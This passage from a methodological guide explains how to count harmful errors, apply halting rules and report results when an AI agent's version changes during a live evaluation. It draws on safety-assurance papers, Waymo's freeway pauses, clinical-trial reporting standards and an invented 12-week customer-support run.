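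The definition of harm has to stay the same when the agent changes. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) makes this point with an aircraft taxiing system that should switch off its machine-learning perception when the aircraft strays too far from its path. Even if engineers later allow a greater distance, the safety metric should count failures against the original limit. If a prompt edit lets the refund agent handle disputes that it used to pass to a person, the team should likewise keep counting errors on those disputes.

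### What a version change does to the count

If the agent changes at task 50 and the team restarts the count at zero, the rule is much less likely to halt the run. With a true error rate of 5% before and after the change, the chance of four errors in either half is only 42%. The table shows the chance of a halt at the fourth error within 100 tasks.

| True rate of harmful errors | One continuous count | New count at task 50 | New count every 25 tasks |
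|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.8% | 0.3% | Under 0.1% |
| 2% | 14% | 3.5% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 74% | 42% | 13% |
| 10% | 99% | 94% | 66% |

A team that edits its prompt often could therefore accidentally disable its halting rule. The count of harmful errors should carry over to each new version unless the team shows that the change fixed what caused them.

Keeping the old error count after a patch can halt an agent that the patch has repaired. If a patch reduces the error rate from 5% to 1%, the new version starts with a count that includes errors it would probably not have made. Among runs that reach task 50 without a halt, the rule would then halt the repaired agent by task 100 about 15% of the time, compared with 0.2% if the count had restarted. If the patch does nothing, the rule halts the agent 66% of the time with the old count and 24% with a new one. The team often can't tell at task 50 which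 kind of patch it has, and an unnecessary pause usually does less harm than leaving a harmful agent running.

After a good repair, the old errors also don't have to count against the agent for long. The team can replay the requests that failed, then try new ones of the same type on copies of the tools. If the patched agent makes no harmful errors on 59 independent new requests, its harmful error rate on that type is below 5% with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 requests with no harmful errors. Someone outside the team can then remove errors with the repaired cause from the count.

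This exception needs its own limit, because engineers can find a specific cause for almost any error after the fact. If they fix each cause, the count may never reach four even though the agent keeps causing harm in new ways. The protocol should therefore include a second count that covers the whole run and includes errors whose causes have been fixed. For 2,000 tasks, ending the run at the 31st harmful error would stop it wrongly about 1.3% of the time if the true rate is 1%, and would detect a true rate of 2% about 94% of the time. Agents under evaluation in July 2026 reached outside systems, which is another reason to set limits on the whole run.

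### How far a clean record carries over

An agent with no harmful errors presents the reverse problem. After *n* clean tasks, the highest error rate still compatible with the record at 95% confidence is:

Upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

If a run has no failures in 300 tasks, its average failure rate is below about 1%. But if only the last 100 tasks used the current version, that version's failure rate could be as high as about 3%.

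After a mid-run change, evidence of harm, but not evidence of safety, should carry over by default. Both defaults assume that the change hasn't made the agent safer until someone shows that it has.

Discarding a long clean record at every update would be expensive, and safety researchers have studied how much of it a team can keep. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, deal with the simpler case of an unchanged system. Their method starts with an assessor's prior confidence, *P*, that the system has no safety-relevant faults at all. It makes no assumption about how often a faulty system would fail, and uses whichever possibility gives the most pessimistic forecast. In simplified notation:

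Chance of no mishap = [*P* + (1 − *P*) × *x*^(1+*k*)] / [*P* + (1 − *P*) × *x*]

Here *k* is the amount of future operation divided by the amount of past operation. The chance that a faulty system would have got through the past without a mishap is *x*, and the method takes the value of *x* that makes the result lowest. With *P* at 92% and *k* at 5, the lowest result is about 95%. For an agent with 300 clean tasks, the forecast depends heavily on the prior confidence:

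| Prior confidence that there are no faults | Future tasks with 95% confidence of no mishap |
|---|---|
| 92% | 1,500 |
| 82% | 300 |
| 50% | 60 |

The forecast covers an amount of work, so a growing fleet uses it up sooner. With 92% prior confidence, the forecast for a fleet of constant size that has operated safely for a year is five more safe years. If the fleet has grown steadily since it started and continues to do so, the forecast covers only about another year and a half.

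Few people would be 92% sure that an agent built on a language model has no harmful faults. Bishop and colleagues do not expect such confidence in self-driving cars for the general public either. For these cars, they instead use a low bound on the accident rate, an approximation they consider valid only for early operation.

For a changed system, the best guide is Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*. The central quantity is φ, the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one, whatever the old one's failure rate was. Even if the old version has an unlimited clean record, confidence in the new one is:

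Confidence = φ × (1 − ε)ⁿ / [φ × (1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ) × (1 − *p*)ⁿ]

Here *n* is the number of clean tasks since the change, *p* is the highest tolerable failure rate, and ε is a lower rate that the assessor had some reason to expect from the start. Before the new version has handled any tasks, the result is φ. A company that is 90% sure its patch did no damage can therefore be at most 90% sure at that point that the patched agent is safe enough, even if the old version completed millions of tasks.

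New evidence then raises that confidence fairly quickly. If *p* is 1% and ε is 0.1%, reaching 95% confidence takes 83 clean tasks when φ is 90%, and 232 when φ is 70%. These are best cases, because they assume an unlimited clean record before the change. A conventional calculation that ignores the old record gives 299 tasks, though its 95% has a somewhat different meaning.

The type of change determines whether an assessor can justify a high φ. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues give the example of adding an independent safety monitor that can override the existing system, so that the new system should fail only where the old one would have. For the refund agent, this could be a check in the payment system that blocks transfers to unknown accounts. A model upgrade is more like replacing the whole system, and the new model may fail on requests the old one handled well.

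When a system is replaced, an assessor may know only that new systems of this kind are usually no worse than old ones. Under that weaker assumption, a longer clean record for the old system eventually lowers confidence in the new one, because the assumption doesn't rule out that the new system is worse precisely when the old one was exceptionally safe.

Even a small doubt about a change can outweigh an excellent record. Strigini (2025) gives the example of an assessor who is 90% sure that the chance of a mishap is one in ten million, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is one in a hundred. The overall chance is then about one in a thousand, and almost all of it comes from the less likely case.

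A later paper, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026), estimates how much an old record is worth when only the surroundings change. Its example is an unchanged self-driving car that moves from winter to summer driving, with a 90% chance that summer is no more dangerous. In that case, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios provide about as much evidence as 120 failure-free summer ones. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, adding the winter record raises confidence from 84.4% to 89.9%, and further winter driving adds little. The calculation uses the weaker assumption about the change, so a team should not extend it to much longer records. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

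Some safety specialists are more sceptical. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that using data from earlier versions to support a claim about machine-learning software is probably infeasible, because nobody can explain how the models work. The blog Safe Autonomy (2022) argues that using mishap-free testing to justify more testing exposes the public to undue risk, as does releasing updates in phases. It suggests relying on the safety case instead of test mileage.

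The 2021 objection is strong for a new model but weaker for an added payment check, because engineers can work out the check's effect without understanding the model. An agent team can reduce the risk to the public by collecting its first evidence from stored requests, or by having a person approve each action before it takes effect.

### Resuming after a patch

A drug trial usually resumes with the same drug after a safety pause, but when an agent run halts, engineers normally patch the agent. The patch creates a new version with no record of its own, and if that version causes another halt, the next patch creates another. A run could end with five versions, none tested on enough tasks to show that it is safe.

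The best way to avoid this loop is to change as little as possible. Withdrawing one permission may stop the harm while the agent continues with its other work. The protocol can specify what may resume after each kind of finding:

| What the review finds | What may resume | Earlier errors that count towards the next halt |
|---|---|---|
| The rater or the log was wrong | The same version | All genuine errors |
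| One permission made the errors possible | The same version without that permission | Errors with any other cause |
| A patch fixed the cause and passed its test | The patched version | Errors with any other cause |
| A patch has not yet passed its test | Nothing except stored tasks | All |
| Nobody can find the cause | Tasks on which a person approves every action | All |

The last option gives an agent halted by bad luck a chance to resume. If it proposes no harmful actions on 300 approved tasks, the team has reasonable evidence that its rate of harmful proposals is below 1%, and no customers were put at risk.

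A team may apply an emergency patch before writing the amendment, but it should not return the agent to full service before the acceptance test. That test draws on the shrinking error budget for the whole series of updates, and Lonkar does not allow a team to reset the budget after undoing a change. A trial release must not modify itself while the team is monitoring it.

Going back to the previous version can be quicker than patching, provided that version doesn't have the same fault. Lonkar advises teams to test the recovery procedure in advance and to keep the old prompts, tool versions and memory format together. A team that has never practised this may discover during a halt that the old version can't read memory written by the newer one.

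### Waymo's freeway pauses

"Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans..." (Fortune, November 2026) reports that California barred Waymo's driverless taxis from freeways on 11 November, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. The company says that no collisions or injuries resulted, so the pause was a response to near misses.

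The pause covered only the part of the service where the problem occurred. A week later the cars were still running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week. Extending the pause beyond California was reasonable, because cars running the same software could make the same mistake at a closure in another state.

Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes can't show when freeway driving should resume, because it covers only surface streets. Even a trouble-free freeway record might include few encounters with the hazard that caused the pause. Suppose that one freeway trip in 500 encounters a construction closure. A new release that completed 3,000 trips without trouble would have passed about six closures, and six successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 39%. Waymo would learn more from a few hundred staged or simulated closures, as long as they resembled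 real ones.

A repair may also take longer than a pause can reasonably last. Carscoops reported in "Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day" (November 2026) that Waymo had issued two safety recalls by 30 November, and that one had no fix yet. Until a fix exists, an operator can only restrict what the system does, stop it or accept the risk.

Waymo's second freeway pause is evidence about how well its release process prevents freeway faults. It does not prove that a repair after the first pause failed, since the two may have had different causes. A regulator that restarted its count of pauses with each software release would lose the evidence about the release process, so the count should cover the whole freeway service.

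## Reporting a run that changed, and judging someone else's

A team can handle every change correctly and still mislead its readers by leaving the changes out of the final report. OpenAI argues that the most useful evaluation reports state what claim the setup was designed to test. If the agent changed during the run, the report should also contain:

- the estimand, in one sentence that says how changes count
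- a timeline giving each version's dates, model snapshot and number of tasks
- every amendment, with its date, its reason and the results its authors had seen
- the results and task mix for each version, next to any combined figure
- every interim look at the outcomes, including looks in tests that the team abandoned
- every halt, with its trigger, its length and what changed before the agent resumed
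- any data left out, with the number of tasks, the reason and the date of the decision

A report's task counts should add up to the number of tasks planned. *Measure Before You Manage* describes a plan to run 24 coding tasks under six memory arrangements each. Eight tasks completed all six, 13 stopped under a budget rule, and three stopped when one method had no options left. Agents started 77 attempts and finished 61, and the comparison used 48 of those. Readers can see from these counts that the comparison covers only a third of the planned tasks.

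A team that replaces its main measure should still report the original one. Zhang and colleagues registered an index of how much more often an agent stops searching after four or five failed results than after one or two. They then found that a simulated agent that decided when to stop based only on elapsed time could score as high as 0.5 on it. Their paper still reports the index, labelled "confounded", and marks which claims are based on registered tests and which on exploratory analysis.

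### Reporting standards from medicine

Researchers report randomised medical trials using a checklist called CONSORT. Its extensions and a related guideline cover much of the list above.

*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) presents CONSORT-AI, the extension of the CONSORT reporting guidelines for trials of AI systems. Item 5(i) reads, "State which version of the AI algorithm was used." Researchers should also report whether the version changed during the trial, what changed and why. Liu and colleagues left out systems that continuously learn from new data because healthcare had no tangible examples at the time.

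*Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* (2024) reviewed 65 trials and found that the median report met 90% of the CONSORT-AI checklist requirements, but that the algorithm version was among the items consistently under-reported. A report can therefore meet most of the checklist and still not identify which version the researchers tested.

DECIDE-AI covers early, small-scale use of AI that supports clinical decisions. In *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022), item 11 requires studies to report the timing of each modification, the reason for it and "any changes in outcomes observed after each of them". This requirement is the closest match to what an agent report needs, but an agent report should not present those changes in outcomes as effects of the modification.

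DECIDE-AI reports that its experts disagreed about whether researchers should modify a system during its evaluation. Vasey and colleagues accept repeated redesign in early studies if it is safe and transparent, with a fixed version for the later trial. They consider changes during a comparative trial questionable unless the protocol provides for them. A team whose agent never reaches a fixed version can't follow that sequence, so its report has to state which versions each conclusion covers.

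*The Adaptive designs CONSORT Extension (ACE) statement* (Dimairo, Pallmann and colleagues, 2020) separates planned adaptations from changes "outside the scope of the pre-planned adaptive design features", which are to be reported "with reasons" (item 3c). Researchers should say whether they made an unplanned change after seeing interim results. Other items cover the planned and actual timing of interim looks (7b), the decisions that followed (14c) and the interim results themselves (17c). Item 15b covers whether participants were similar from one stage to the next; in an agent evaluation, the equivalent is reporting the task mix at each stage.

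One sentence can be enough to explain a change, as one of the statement's examples shows. A stroke trial changed a secondary outcome into a joint primary one, and its report explains that the FDA requested the change 30 months after the start, "when the trial was still blinded". The detail about blinding helps readers judge what the researchers could have known at the time.

Dimairo and colleagues exclude trials that changed only because of outside information, as an agent run does when its provider withdraws the model. CONSERVE, published in 2021 after the pandemic had disrupted many trials, covers such cases. Its checklists have four parts: the extenuating circumstances, the important modifications, the parties responsible and any interim data analyses.

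*Research interrupted* (Reid, Molloy and colleagues, 2022) applies CONSERVE to CYCLE, a trial of in-bed cycling for intensive-care patients on ventilators. Recruitment stopped in March 2020 with 197 of 360 planned patients enrolled. The paper gives a dated timeline, explains what each hospital had to confirm before restarting, and separates procedures missed because of the pandemic from those missed for reasons the protocol allowed.

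Even this careful report has a figure in its abstract that needs checking. The share of intensive-care treatments attempted after the halt is listed as 100%, apparently because staff tried at least once to treat each of the five patients still in intensive care. But the detailed results show that they attempted cycling, the treatment under test, on only three of five scheduled days. They attempted the main outcome assessment for five of the six patients who still needed it and completed it for three.

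CONSORT 2025 has succeeded the 2010 edition. *Sequential chemo-immunotherapy followed by standard versus reduced thoracic radiotherapy* (2026), a lung cancer trial, used it together with CONSERVE. CONSORT-AI and the adaptive-design extension follow the 2010 numbering, so it is safer to cite their items by wording as well as number. The AI guidelines remain in use. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* (2026), for example, recommends both CONSORT-AI and DECIDE-AI. None of the items described here requires reporting the number of tasks per version, so agent teams have to add that themselves.

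### What an outsider can check in a registry

A public registry keeps dated copies of a study's plan, so outsiders can compare the plan with what happened. The AEA RCT Registry (2025) holds the change history of a trial at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria. Health workers there drafted a care plan for each patient, received feedback from a language model, and could then revise the care plan. Physicians at the clinics rated both versions without knowing which was which.

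| Field | Entry of 27 January 2025 | Entry of 16 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention starts | 21 January 2025 | 30 January 2025 |
| Intervention ends | 30 April 2025 | 26 May 2025 |
| Trial ends | 31 July 2025 | 17 October 2025 |
| Model | Not given | o1-mini-2024-09-12 |
| Sample | Not given | 660 visits, 491 correctly randomised |

An outsider can confirm that the first entry was public three days before the intervention began, and that the researchers report using one model snapshot throughout. The later entry also explains why some ratings are missing. Until 24 February, the plans did not reach the physicians in a properly random order, so the researchers discarded the ratings from the 169 visits in that period, about a quarter of the total, but kept the laboratory results from all 660 visits. The exclusion is fairly reassuring because it is defined by a range of dates and has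 a stated cause unrelated to how well the model did.

The history gives no reason for the later end dates. The faulty period lasted 26 days, and the intervention ended 26 days later than planned, so the researchers may have extended it to replace the lost ratings. They probably didn't keep extending the trial until it succeeded, since they reported that on-site physicians saw "little to no improvement".

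All these changes appear in a single update, almost eight months after the intervention ended, so the history can't show when the researchers made each decision or what results they had seen by then. A team evaluating agents can avoid this doubt by posting each amendment publicly before it takes effect.

### A 12-week run, reported two ways

In this invented example, a company evaluates a customer-support agent from 1 June to 23 August 2026, with 500 eligible requests a week. Its protocol names the maintained service as the estimand. A request counts as resolved if the customer does not raise the same problem again within seven days.

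| Dates | Version or event | Action taken | Requests | Resolved | Harmful errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–14 June (weeks 1–2) | Version 1 | Run starts | 1,000 | 740 (74.0%) | 1 |
| 15 June–5 July (weeks 3–5) | Version 2: typo in the prompt fixed | Recorded only | 1,250 | 931 (74.5%) | 2 |
| 29 June–19 July (weeks 5–7) | Version 3: order-lookup tool replaced after its supplier closed it | Acceptance test, then a random half of week 5's requests | 1,000 | 750 (75.0%) | 1 |
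| 13–29 July (weeks 7–9) | Version 4: new model snapshot, as the provider was retiring the old one | Acceptance test, then a random half of week 7's requests | 950 | 760 (80.0%) | 8 |
| 29 July–2 August (week 9) | Halt: agent had changed delivery addresses on the wrong accounts | Agent paused; staff take over | 300 | 246 (82.0%) | 0 |
| 3–23 August (weeks 10–12) | Version 5: version 4 without permission to change addresses | Agent resumes | 1,440 | 1,166 (81.0%) | 2 |
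| 3–23 August (weeks 10–12) | Address changes | Staff handle them | 60 | 51 (85.0%) | 0 |
| Total | | | 6,000 | 4,644 (77.4%) | 14 |

The people who approved the changes had not seen any success rates. In week 9 they had seen the harmful errors, because the halting rule depended on them. The final report may state:

> From 1 June to 23 August 2026, the support service resolved 77.4% of 6,000 eligible requests (95% interval 76.3% to 78.5%). This figure covers the whole period, including updates, a pause and 360 requests that staff handled. Five versions of the agent handled the other 5,640, with success rates from 74.0% to 81.0%. The current version resolved 81.0% of 1,440 requests (78.9% to 83.0%), but it no longer handles address changes. In the one week when requests were randomly split between the old and new models, the new model's success rate was 3.6 points higher (−3.8 to 11.0), which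 is not enough to establish that it is better. The agent made 14 harmful errors. The company paused it on 29 July, after the fifth harmful error in a block of 100 requests, and withdrew the permission involved. Nobody looked at the success rates until the last outcomes arrived on 30 August.

A careless report of the same run might say:

> In a 12-week live evaluation, our agent correctly resolved 77% of 6,000 customer requests. Its success rate rose from 74% at launch to 81% after we upgraded the model.

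Every number in the careless paragraph is correct, but it would still mislead a buyer. Staff handled 360 of the 6,000 requests, and no version of the agent had a success rate of 77%. The paragraph attributes a seven-point gain to the new model, although the only randomized comparison showed a gain of about half that, with an interval that includes zero.

The pause is the most serious omission. The rate of harmful errors rose about sevenfold, from 4 in 3,250 requests before the new model to 8 in 950 with version 4. A buyer who plans to let the agent change addresses needs to know about these errors, even if the new model did not cause them.

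### Warning signs in someone else's report

Most warning signs can have innocent explanations, and a reader can sometimes estimate how likely those are. Suppose another 12-week run had three changes, one straight after each of its three worst weeks. If the timing had nothing to do with the scores, the chance of this would be 1 in 165, because there are 165 ways to choose three different weeks from the 11 that a change could follow. The chance that at least two of the three changes would follow one of the worst weeks is about 15%, so two such changes would be only weak evidence that the scores influenced the timing.

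A team that can't answer a reader's question may have done nothing wrong, but its report supports only a weaker claim. *Measure Before You Manage* handles this well. Its records identify the model only as "claude-opus-4.8", and it states that "the served revision is unpinned", so it doesn't claim that the model's serving conditions stayed the same.

| Warning sign | What to ask for | Answer that would settle the doubt |
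|---|---|---|
| One headline number over several versions | The estimand in the original protocol, and each version's results and task mix | The protocol chose the maintained service before the run, and the report claims nothing more; or the current version's own results support the claim |
| Changes clustered after bad weeks | The date and reason for each change, and who had seen the scores | The reasons predate the bad weeks, as a supplier's closure notice might; or a random comparison over the same period shows the same gain |
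| A new judge model partway through | Both judges' scores for the same stored transcripts | The conclusion holds when the judge named in the protocol scores the whole run |
| Missing task counts | The number of tasks eligible, started, finished and excluded for each version | The counts add up, and the conclusion holds even if every excluded task counts as a failure |
| An alias in place of a snapshot | The model name the provider returned for each task, and results from fixed tasks repeated during the run | The provider documents that the name referred to one snapshot throughout, and the fixed tasks show no change large enough to matter |
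| An unexplained end date | The planned end date or sample size, and the dated decision to stop | The run ended as planned or crossed a boundary set in the protocol; or an outside event ended it and the results played no part in the decision |
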